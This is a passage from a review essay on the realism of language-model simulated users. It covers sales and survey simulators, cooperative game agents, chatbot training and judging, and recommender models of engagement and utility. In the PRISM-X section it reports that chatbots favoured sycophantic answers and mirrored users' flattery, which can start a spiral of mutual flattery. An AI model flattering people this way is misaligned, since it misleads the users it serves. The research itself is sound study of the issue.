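Chen took 374 of the conversations and stopped each at several points. At each stop, a simulator received the parent's profile and everything said so far, and wrote the next message. Another language model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. The table shows how often it rated a message as considering a purchase, one step short of deciding.

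| What the agent had just done | Real parents | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Pitched the service | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Pressed for a sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |

In one case, a real parent replied that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked the price. The simulator was nearly right after a neutral question but badly wrong after a pitch, so the problem is how it reacts to selling, not just a general tendency to sound interested. A company that tested its agent on these simulated parents would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

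Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient shrank the average error in its messages from 0.24 of a step too interested to 0.04 of a step too reluctant. But the messages were 0.10 of a step too interested compared with those of parents who never paid, and 0.19 too reluctant compared with those of parents who did. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to disengage but not which customers should disengage.

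Even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern, because its replies can't depend on whether the real parent later paid. Suppose that after a certain exchange, half of parents say they are busy and never pay, and the other half ask the price and do pay. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time, so it would seem too interested compared with the parents who didn't pay and too reluctant compared with those who did. The reactions in the table are therefore stronger evidence against the simulator than the comparison by outcome. Chen doesn't report whether the new instruction corrected those reactions.

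Simulated users can also react wrongly because changing one detail of a prompt can change what the model assumes about everything else. In a real experiment on prices, the researcher randomly chooses who sees the high price, so both groups contain the same kinds of people. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui, 2023) points out that changing the price in a prompt can also shift things the prompt doesn't specify. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) applies this to the simulated user, who may implicitly become a different person. For example, if the model simulates richer shoppers when the price is high, simulated demand will fall too little.

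A language model can give realistic answers and still wrongly predict how an intervention will affect people. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared three language models with data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. The realism of the models' answers was only weakly related to how accurately the models predicted the effects of interventions, and making the answers more realistic could make those predictions worse.

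### When simulators agree

A researcher without human data might run several simulators and trust the results they agree on. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this idea with six language models and 60 survey questions that people in 12 countries had already answered.

Disagreement between simulators can reveal only the part of their error that differs between them. Suppose that 40 percent of Germans agree with a statement and six simulators put the figure between 58 and 62 percent. The simulators hardly disagree, but all are wrong by about 20 points. In Zerhoudi's data, 58 percent of the variance in the errors was common to all six simulators.

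Some of the shared error cancels out when a researcher compares two countries. If the simulators overstate agreement by 20 points in both Germany and Japan, they will still get the difference between the two right. About 65 percent of the shared error was constant across countries. Disagreement between simulators was therefore a better warning sign for comparisons than for single countries. Given one estimate that was clearly off by more than 10 points and one that clearly wasn't, the simulators disagreed more about the bad one 87 percent of the time for comparisons and 71 percent for single countries.

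Disagreement is useful for choosing which comparisons to check first, but low disagreement doesn't make a comparison reliable. Of the comparisons that could be judged from the data, 64 percent were off by more than 10 points. When Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, 55 percent of the rest were still that far off.

Errors could cancel in the same way when a developer compares two versions of a system, provided the simulator is equally wrong about both. They don't always cancel. In Chen's figures, the share of real parents considering a purchase was 41.8 percentage points higher after a pitch than after a neutral question, while for simulated parents the difference was 70.5 points.

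### More samples, mixtures and human data

Running a simulator more often reduces only the part of its error that comes from random variation in its answers. When Zerhoudi examined survey questions with ordered answers, this variation made up 9 percent of squared error for one simulator and about 1 percent or less for the other five.

Taking more samples doesn't add the missing variety either. Kuric and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 with one persona at a time, each matching a participant, instead of asking about a whole group. The personas chose an average of 1.16 different elements per task, so nearly all of them clicked in the same place.

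Mixing different simulators adds some variety. Mehri and colleagues randomly chose either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 to play the user in each conversation. For coding, the mixture's divergence from real users was 0.226, compared with 0.246 for Gemini alone and 0.248 for GPT-5.4 alone. This improvement is small, given that real users diverge from each other by only 0.028. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much like Gemma 4 31B, and mixing the two raised the divergence to 0.346, from 0.297 for Gemma alone.

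A mixture of simulators can't include behaviour that none of them shows, or correct an average that they all get wrong in the same direction. None of these studies tested whether mixtures react more realistically. But Chen found that simulators based on Claude and on DeepSeek overstated, by almost the same amount, the interest of parents who didn't pay, so combining those two would have done little to correct the error.

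Human data can correct a wrong average. Zerhoudi measured the simulators' error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the estimates worse, so the method needs real answers to the same question from at least some countries. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers who use simulated participants to confirm a hypothesis also have to check such corrections against human evidence.

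Training on human conversations can make simulated users more varied. UserLM-8b, a small model trained on WildChat, came closest to real users on writing, with a divergence of 0.411. This result overstates the similarity because the model's training data overlapped with the test conversations.

The best evidence that human data can make simulated users react more realistically comes from a Google study, *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026). It recorded 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. About a fifth of the shopping tasks used a version designed to be confusing and unhelpful. The researchers gave simulators only the conversations with the good recommender, as training data or as examples in the prompt, and then had them talk to the bad one. Like the human participants, these simulators showed more frustration, asked more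 clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations. A simulator given instructions but no human examples adapted less realistically.

The improvement was only partial, since a program trained to recognise simulated conversations still did so with 99 percent accuracy. Meshi and colleagues also had a language model judge frustration from the text, and its judgments correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with what participants said they had felt. Other people who read the conversations did no better, so the text may not show how a customer feels.

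What the training rewards matters as well. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, note that a simulator trained to predict each next action can still click far too much or too little over a whole session. They therefore compare the simulated session with a real one. For each kind of action, such as a purchase, the simulator's penalty is

|simulated count − real count| / (real count + 0.1)

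This discourages excessive clicking, but it can also suppress rare behaviour. Suppose one real session in ten ends in a purchase, and the simulator can't predict which one. If it never buys anything, its average penalty is 0.09. If it buys in a random tenth of sessions, the realistic rate, its average penalty is 0.98, because each purchase that the real shopper didn't make adds a penalty of 10. This penalty alone would train the simulator never to buy. Tang and colleagues also reward it for choosing the kinds of product that the real shopper chose, which works against this effect.

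Even a simulator that imitated shoppers perfectly would give a researcher only a policy, with no known reward to check a user model against.

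## Does what is learned from simulated users work for real ones?

How polite, varied or convincing simulated users are may not show how useful they are for training an assistant. To find out, researchers have to develop a system with simulated users and then test it with real people. Much of this work has used a cooking game.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. Both get the same score.

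Programs trained by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play, had already beaten experts at competitive games like Go. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this wouldn't work for cooperation, because a player's mistakes help an opponent but hurt a teammate. In their example, a program that assumes a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. A program that assumes a perfect teammate expects 8 points and gets 1 if the teammate makes a mistake.

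Some agents trained only with artificial partners, either copies of themselves or a population of agents that learned together. Others trained with a program that imitated people, fitted to half of the 12 to 17 games recorded in each of five kitchens. Then 60 people each played with one type of agent. The agents trained with the imitation scored higher than both other types in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of those types in the remaining two.

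The advantage was smaller than in simulation, where a second imitation, fitted to the other half of the games, had stood in for the human player. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapted to the self-play agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually expected everyone to go round the same way, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The imitation never learned to give way, so simulation made bad agents look even worse than they were.

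The imitation was also more erratic than a self-play agent, so practising with it exposed an agent to more situations. That exposure, rather than the imitation's resemblance to people, might explain the result. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Practising with beginners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) gave good reason to take that explanation seriously in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and kept three versions of each: untrained, at half its final skill, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 as partners. The different starting points produced partners with different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right, and the three versions added different levels of skill.

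In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with any other type, including an agent trained with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred it. Its performance depended on training with unskilled partners. When Strouse and colleagues left out these earlier versions, the agent's average with a simulated human fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7, and it also did significantly worse with people. An untrained network doesn't behave like a real person, but training with one teaches the agent not to rely on its partner.

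However, the model of people in this comparison was learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. The study shows that varied artificial partners can be better to practise with than a weak model of people, but it does not show that human data are unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining artificial partners with human data.

Later studies also found that variety helps. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with varied, suboptimal partners worked when tested with 40 people, though scores were generally lower than with artificial partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They had 73 people play with six types of agent in two kitchens. Their agent scored highest, although it had not trained in either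 kitchen and four of the other five had.

The fifth rival had practised in varied kitchens but only with itself, so varied partners probably helped. More variety among partners isn't always better, though. Zhang and colleagues' practice partners scored 0.30 on the study's measure of how differently partners behaved, while those of one rival method scored 0.43. None of the agents that people played with had trained on human data, so the study doesn't show whether a good model of people would have helped further.

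Everyone in these kitchens wants to deliver soup, so the agents don't have to infer anyone's goal. Strouse and colleagues point out that their method isn't designed to infer what people want. An agent can learn to work with a stranger without learning anything about the stranger's preferences.

### Helping someone build an unknown house

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a task in which the assistant does have to infer a goal. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a player can see a house plan that is hidden from the assistant. The assistant has to guess from the player's actions what to build next, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans.

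To train it, the researchers needed a simulated player. They recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared several ways of modelling a player. The table shows three models' error in predicting what people did next when building alone (lower is better), and how much of a house each model finished in ten minutes without help.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
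|---|---|---|
| Plans, but doesn't imitate people | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The pure imitation model predicted single actions best but built poorly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding some planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the pace much closer to a human's. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the others, and the models that combined imitation and planning seemed to produce the best assistants. A researcher who chose the simulated player with the lowest prediction error would therefore have picked a worse one for training an assistant.

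People then played with the chosen assistant and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the chosen assistant than when they worked alone. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones.

This is good evidence that a simulated player based on very little human data can be useful. Real people used only the assistant trained with the chosen simulated player, so the results don't show which simulated player is best for them. The researchers also assigned the goal, so the assistant learned to recognise a house on a plan, not what kind of house somebody would like to live in.

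### Training a chatbot on different simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, made the comparison missing from the Minecraft study. They propose judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it serves real people. To test this, they trained copies of the same small chatbot, changing only the simulated user.

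1. A language model summarised what each user in WildChat, the collection of real chats mentioned earlier, had been trying to achieve.
2. A simulator received one of these goals and talked to the chatbot for up to five turns. The chatbot saw only the messages.
3. Two other language models, which knew the goal, scored the conversation from 0 to 10.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot to get higher scores.

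The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user. A second version opened with a real user's first message, and a third received a random personality trait, such as impatience. The researchers expected each version to be more realistic than the last. For the fourth simulator, they fine-tuned the same language model on messages from real WildChat users.

The first test of the chatbots used 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. Each conversation came with a checklist for a good reply, and other language models scored the replies against it. In the second test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two chatbots side by side, and chose the better reply at each of at least five turns. In the table, a win rate of 50 percent means training made no difference.

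| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against original chatbot, benchmark | Wins against original chatbot, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play with real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play with personality | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

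People noticed no improvement in the chatbot trained on plain role-play, although its average score with its own simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A developer who looked only at that score would have thought the training was a great success. When people compared the two chatbots directly, they preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3 percent of the time. They often described it as more personal and attentive, and the other as stiff and full of bullet points.

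Testing a chatbot on a simulator it hadn't trained with gave a better warning. The chatbot trained with the plain role-player scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, while the chatbot trained with that simulator scored 82.5. The second chatbot showed no such loss with the plain role-player, where it scored 88.7. Suh and colleagues suggest using this kind of cross-check in place of a study with people. That is plausible, but people have judged only two of the trained chatbots, too few to establish how well it works.

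On the benchmark, the chatbots ranked in the order that the researchers expected from the realism of their simulators. The comparison of fine-tuned simulators of different sizes is more convincing evidence that realism predicts usefulness, because there the researchers measured one kind of realism directly. The larger simulators predicted real users' messages better, and chatbots trained with them met more of the checklist (60.7 percent for the smallest simulator, 61.5 for the middle one and 64.8 for the largest). Using a larger and more capable model for role-play made no significant difference.

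The benchmark favours the fine-tuned simulator, because its test conversations come from the same collection as the simulator's training data. The study with people doesn't have this problem, but it covers only writing, and only the two ends of the range. On the benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no significant difference for maths or coding. People asking for help with a spreadsheet might therefore not notice any improvement.

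It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned simulator helped because it was realistic or because it was difficult. Its simulated users withheld information and expressed themselves vaguely, so the chatbot had to handle more situations. The untrained cooks helped for a similar reason without being realistic at all. The gain from random personalities on the benchmark suggests variety accounts for part of the effect. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a chatbot on simulated users who are varied and difficult in ways real users aren't, then let people judge it.

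### Simulated users as judges

Developers also use simulated users to predict which of several finished models people will prefer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a question about personalisation. For the earlier PRISM dataset, 1,500 people had rated chatbot answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them came back and talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which.

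One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. The personalised version added a short list of numbers for each person, learned from that person's own ratings. The last was a Llama model prompted with a description of the person, based on their demographics and in some cases also their past preferences.

People preferred both fine-tuned models, the personalised and the pooled, to the ordinary one, and liked the model given a personal description least. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the ordinary model and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. The extra gain from personalisation was small, and it was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the rankings made after the conversation.

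Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

Both versions put the two fine-tuned models first and the prompted model last, as people did. The models' support among simulated users correlated with their support among people at 0.98 or more. But the version that read the real conversations had a correlation of 0.99 even though it put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one. With only four models, two of them clearly ahead, such a correlation is weak evidence on the close comparison that the experiment was about.

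A researcher who had used only simulated users would have correctly concluded that fine-tuning beats a description in the prompt, at least for these fairly small models. Their conclusion about whether personal ratings add anything to pooled ones would have depended on which simulation they ran. People hardly distinguished the models with and without personal ratings either, so ranking them in the wrong order isn't a serious error. But it shows that the simulation can't establish which model is better when the difference is as small as the one personalisation made here.

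Predictions for individuals were much worse. The table shows how often each judge's top choice was the participant's favourite model, how often it was the model shown first on the page or in the prompt, and how often it was the one shown last. Guessing would give 25 percent in every column. For the participants themselves, the first column shows how often their ratings and their ranking agreed on a favourite.

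| Judge | Participant's favourite | First model shown | Last model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Simulated user reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The bias towards the first model didn't spoil the overall ranking, because the researchers had shuffled the models. If they had always listed the personalised model first, it would have had a huge advantage unrelated to personalisation. Even with shuffling, the bias adds noise to each judgement, which may partly explain why the simulated users were so poor at predicting individuals.

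People and simulated users had similar preferences for longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, meaning ones with too much agreement and flattery. They differed on relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot presents itself as a friend rather than a tool. A higher relationship-seeking score raised a model's odds of coming first by 12 percent among people, but lowered them by about 4 percent among simulated users who held their own conversations.

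Yet those same simulated users asked for the chatbot's opinions and tried to build rapport more than people did. They scored 4.4 out of 10 on average for this relationship-seeking, compared with 2.2 for people, but they didn't reward the chatbot for acting like a friend. Fine-tuning on people's ratings had made the models more relationship-seeking, so a developer who relied on simulated users would underestimate how strongly real ratings push a chatbot in that direction.

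Longer conversations with simulated users would mislead the developer too. When a person became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next message, and vice versa. But the chatbot became less flattering when a simulated user became more so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a spiral of mutual flattery that occurs with people.

### Inferring how someone likes to write

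*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) comes closest to studying a learned user model, because a program had to infer preferences from behaviour. GPT-4o summarised a Wikipedia article, and the user revised the summary to suit an audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. The program then used the revision to write a better summary of the next article.

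Gröner and Chiou compared two ways of learning from a user's revisions against a baseline that learned nothing. One put the user's last five revisions into the prompt as examples. The other kept a written list of the user's preferences and updated it after every revision. They measured success by how similar the program's summary was to the version the user returned.

With GPT-4o playing the user, both methods beat the baseline after a single revision, then stopped improving for the rest of the 20 articles. The simulated users' revisions were more extreme and more consistent than people's, so there was almost nothing left to learn after the first one. GPT-4o was also the model learning from the revisions, so the user's style it had to imitate was its own, much like fitting a model to data that the same model generated.

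The researchers then tested the methods with people, using ten articles and two audiences. When revising for children, people wrote shorter versions than the simulated users did, averaging 88 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 157. People also used a more varied vocabulary, but the simulated users' text was easier to read. Many people only cut sentences and left the rest unchanged.

With real users, the examples produced no significant improvement between the first and last articles. The list of preferences did, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust that result. It rests on eight people, all of whom seemed to have just deleted sentences. Using the list also made participants wait longer, which may have driven away the more careful ones. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method was worth using, which contradicts the simulation results.

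That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. After the researchers excluded people who finished too quickly or left the first summary unchanged, only 30 of the 64 who completed the study remained, in groups of 8 to 13. A moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed in groups that small. The measure of success is also doubtful, since users may leave a summary unchanged either because they like it or because they are tired. The measure correlated only weakly (0.37) with people's own ratings of how suitable the summaries were. The study does show that the quick and complete success in simulation didn't happen with people.

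One revision shows what the methods missed. A participant was writing for young children, with instructions to make the text exciting and fun to listen to. They cut a summary about Google's NotebookLM, an AI note-taking tool, down to two dry sentences. The program inferred that they preferred a factual tone without imagery. More probably, they had shortened the summary and not bothered to liven up what was left.

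The program could not represent effort, so it treated everything the participant left unchanged as something they liked. This is the kind of misspecified user model described earlier, and more revisions by the same person would have made the mistake look better supported. Simulated users never exposed the mistake because they don't get tired. Gröner and Chiou found that simulated users even rewrote summaries that were already suitable, unless a separate step first checked whether any change was necessary.

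The program also missed things people did on purpose. It recorded that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but not the lengths, so later summaries didn't get shorter. It rarely inferred why someone had removed a passage, and it failed to pick up the informal, slightly imperfect style that some participants thought right for children.

### Which remedies have people tested?

In their 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggested making agents work better with people by training them with a wide range of human models, having them adapt to each person during play, and regularly collecting new games between people and the current agent.

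Several studies with people now support training with varied partners, but all of them used Overcooked. Studies on a wider range of tasks support using human data. The chatbot study is the cleanest test, because its chatbots differed only in the simulated user. Only Strouse and colleagues compared the two remedies directly, and they found that training with varied partners worked better than training with a weak model of people. None of these studies has tested on people whether a varied set of good human models would do better than either remedy alone.

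The evidence that adapting to the individual helps with real people is weaker. Zhang and colleagues' agent predicts what will happen next in the kitchen, so it has to anticipate its partner. From the agent's internal state, the researchers could estimate how skilled an artificial partner was, and the estimates improved during a game. In one situation, the agent put its last onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but used it to complete a soup in another pot if the partner was a beginner. With people, the estimates roughly matched their self-reported experience, and participants rated this agent the most adaptable. But the researchers tested the agent without prediction only in simulation, so its higher scores with people may come more from the varied training than from the adaptation.

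In the two studies that adapted to people's preferences, the benefit was small or uncertain. In PRISM-X, using a person's own ratings from two years earlier added about 1.5 points out of 100. In the writing task, learning from revisions brought no reliable gain, although the problem had looked solved after one example with simulated users.

None of these studies collected new data from people as the system changed. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training, and they suggest repeatedly retraining the simulator as one possible solution. They fine-tuned their own simulator on conversations people had with chatbots in 2023 and early 2024, so its data included no reactions to the assistant it later helped train.

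## Can a recommender system infer what its users value?

A recommender system, the program that decides which videos or posts to show each person, records what people click, how long they watch and when they come back, but not whether they were glad they watched. Platforms usually treat this behaviour, which they call *engagement*, as a measure of how much people benefit (their utility). But someone who keeps watching because they enjoy the videos can show the same engagement as someone who finds it hard to stop, even though they don't benefit equally.

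### More watching, less value

Kleinberg and colleagues work out how much each kind of viewer gains. As before, q is the probability that a viewer still wants more after a video, and p is the probability that a video triggers an impulse to continue. Let v be the average value of a video that the viewer wants, and W the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. On average, for someone who opens the app,

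session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the videos the viewer wants. The second covers those they watch on impulse after they have had enough, each of which lowers the total by W. If v is 5 and W is 1, the keen viewer's four videos are worth 16 in total, and the stuck viewer's four are worth about 1.

The paper assumes a platform that wants only to benefit its users but can measure only session length. Suppose the platform gradually makes its videos more moreish, which raises p, while v stays at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.5.

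| Chance of an impulse (p) | Average session length | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the viewer foresees that a session would have negative net value for them, so they stop opening the app. The platform's measured engagement triples and then falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions always have zero net value for the viewer.

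If the platform had instead raised q from 0.5 to 0.75 and left p at 0, session length and net value would both have doubled. Session lengths alone don't show which change the platform has made. Even without impulses, engagement can rise while value falls. If someone stretches a short tutorial over many videos, q might rise to 0.75 while v falls to 1.5. Sessions would then double in length, but their net value would halve.

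According to the paper, if the most engaging content in this model isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold people's interest longer while giving them less per item. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly the best a platform can do.

The number of people who open the app is another clue. If sessions get longer while fewer people start one, the content is probably becoming more moreish. This works because the viewers in the model decide sensibly whether to open the app, even though they can't always decide when to close it. Habits also affect the decision to open the app, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave them to future work.

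### What return visits might reveal

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) infer utility from when people return to an app. They call a person's reflective side System 2 and the impulsive side System 1. They reason that people keep returning to an app that is useful to them, whereas the pull of a session that merely left them wanting more soon wears off.

They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at which a user visits is

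rate = μ + Σ ( a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s) )

The sum runs over all the user's earlier visits, and s is the time since each one. μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of earlier visits. Each visit directly sets off an average of a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through utility, and these effects fade at the rates b₁ and b₂. Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw. The method learns two lists of numbers for each user, one for what they find moreish and one for what they find useful, and compares each list with a description of the items in the session.

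The assumption that impulse fades faster than utility (b₁ > b₂) is what separates the two. In the main simulations, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If we measure time in days, the effect of impulse halves about every 4 hours and the effect of utility about every 17 hours.

Suppose a session of celebrity gossip leads to an average of 0.4 extra visits through impulse and 0.1 through utility, while a skiing lesson leads to 0.1 through impulse and 0.4 through utility. Both lead to 0.5 extra visits in total, so counting visits wouldn't distinguish them. But 9 percent of the extra visits after gossip come more than a day later, compared with 30 percent after a lesson.

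Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data of this kind determine μ, both fading rates and both lists if the two rates differ. The proof also requires the platform to have an accurate description of every item, to show the user enough different kinds of content, and to choose what it shows without regard to when the user visited before. They call this last condition crucial, and a recommender that learns from each visit could easily violate it.

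The proof relies on a classical result that a mixture of exponential curves with different rates can be separated into its components in only one way. The data therefore determine a fast part and a slow part. Calling the slow part "utility" is a separate, normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and no record of visits could disprove it.

In a generate-and-fit test with 1,000 items, the estimates became more accurate with more data. When the two fading rates, b₁ and b₂, were equal, the estimates of what the user found moreish and useful were very poor. They improved as the rates moved apart, until b₁ was about four times b₂.

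Each fit in that comparison used about a million sessions. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. The paper suggests pooling data from users who behave alike, but those users may not value the same things.

The researchers also used the estimates to make recommendations. Choosing the ten items with the highest estimated utility gave the simulated user as much utility as the set-up allowed. Choosing by moreishness and utility combined, a stand-in for engagement, gave only about half as much, even when the user's two lists conflicted only slightly. These results show how much a platform could gain if the model is true of its users. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the model in the real world.

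### A user who returns out of habit

They also say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. A user with a lasting habit might, for example, regret the time they spend on gossip. Each gossip session would strengthen their habit of opening the app, and the habit would take days to fade. The same user might also watch skiing lessons, which they value. After a lesson, they would come back within hours to check a detail and then go skiing.

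For this user, gossip has the slow effect and lessons have the fast one. If the effects are the same sizes as before, the model will estimate a utility effect of 0.4 for a gossip session and 0.1 for a lesson. A recommender that maximised estimated utility would show this user gossip and drop the lessons.

Another person might love gossip and find skiing lessons gripping only for the moment. This person would return at the same times as the first user, so the two are observationally equivalent, like the biased and unbiased users whose choices matched exactly in the simulations by Biechy and colleagues. The formula fits the habitual user perfectly, so a test of fit wouldn't reveal the problem. Neither would a generate-and-fit test, because the researcher who writes the generator also decides that the slow effect is utility.

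Other habits do less harm. If someone opens the app at the same bus stop every morning regardless of what it showed them the day before, their visits will have little effect on which kind of content the model ranks higher. The model can also underestimate utility. If an app helps someone find a flat, they will have no reason to return, and the model will rate the most useful session as one of the least useful.

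Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together. They expect their method to distinguish higher from lower utility correctly more often than engagement does, at least across many users. That is plausible, but it could be true on average even if the method reversed the two for the most habitual users.

### Ratings as a second signal

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In their model, each item offers a user some *enrichment*, which is what the user really wants to maximise, and some *temptation*, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

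choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Ratings depend on a similar score, with a weight r in place of c. The main identifying assumption is that r is larger than c for every user, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

The user in their model can also choose to do something other than use the platform. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. A recommender that simply offers the most enriching item may achieve nothing, because the user may do something else instead.

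The table gives an invented example in which c is 0.25. The user's alternative is either online gambling, with an enrichment of −2 and a choice score of 4, or revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3.75.

| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | User's enrichment if the alternative is gambling | User's enrichment if the alternative is revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
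| Long documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 9 |
| Popular science | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cats | 1 | 10 | 7.75 | 1 | 1 |

The popular science video is best for the gambler because it is tempting enough to keep them from gambling, while the documentary is best for the student, who will ignore it and revise. Offering all three videos is worse for both users, because they will watch the cat video. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knew all these values, and how likely each alternative was, should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round, counting what the user would do instead.

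A real platform has to estimate the values, and knowing that r is larger than c isn't enough by itself. Suppose a platform has worked out one user's rating score and choice score for two films. Both settings below satisfy the assumption.

| | Rating score | Choice score | Enrichment if r = 1 and c = 0.25 | Enrichment if r = 0.75 and c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Film B | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.25 |

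Film A is more enriching if temptation doesn't affect ratings, but film B is more enriching if temptation affects them even a little. The researchers' program estimates both weights for each user, partly by assuming that a few numbers can describe each user and each film. It also needs an estimate of how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which the researchers suggest getting from brief surveys. The program assumes that an alternative's enrichment is unrelated to its choice score, which may not hold for gambling, a problem partly because people choose it so readily.

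The researchers simulated 1,000 users whose behaviour followed the model. Their method gave these users more enrichment than recommending by ratings, by clicks, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone. It did so whether the platform's items were more or less enriching than the alternatives, and even when it had to estimate the values from data.

They also ran a test using real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation website. The dataset doesn't record which films people saw recommended and which they chose, so the researchers reconstructed this from the times of the ratings by simulating a recommender. They also assumed that temptation doesn't affect MovieLens ratings, so r is 1. They then fitted their model, treated the estimates as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their method again did best.

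No real user received a recommendation from the method, so this test doesn't prove it effective for "consumption of real items by real users", as Anwar and colleagues say it does. The films and ratings are real, but the users who benefit are simulated according to the model. The assumption about r also makes enrichment equal to the rating by definition, so the test can't show whether the method separates the two.

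### Steering people off the app

Another approach is to decide in advance that very long sessions are bad and train a recommender to prevent them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, tested this on simulated users with a habitual part and a goal-directed part. The habitual part learns from past rewards, and the goal-directed part plans ahead. A user acts on a weighted average of the two:

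Q = β × Q(goal-directed) + (1 − β) × Q(habitual)

Suppose the habitual part assigns a value of 5 to scrolling and 2 to going to bed, and the goal-directed part assigns 1 to scrolling and 4 to going to bed. A user whose weight on the goal-directed part is β = 0.6 prefers going to bed, by 3.2 to 2.6, and one with β = 0.4 prefers scrolling, by 3.4 to 2.8.

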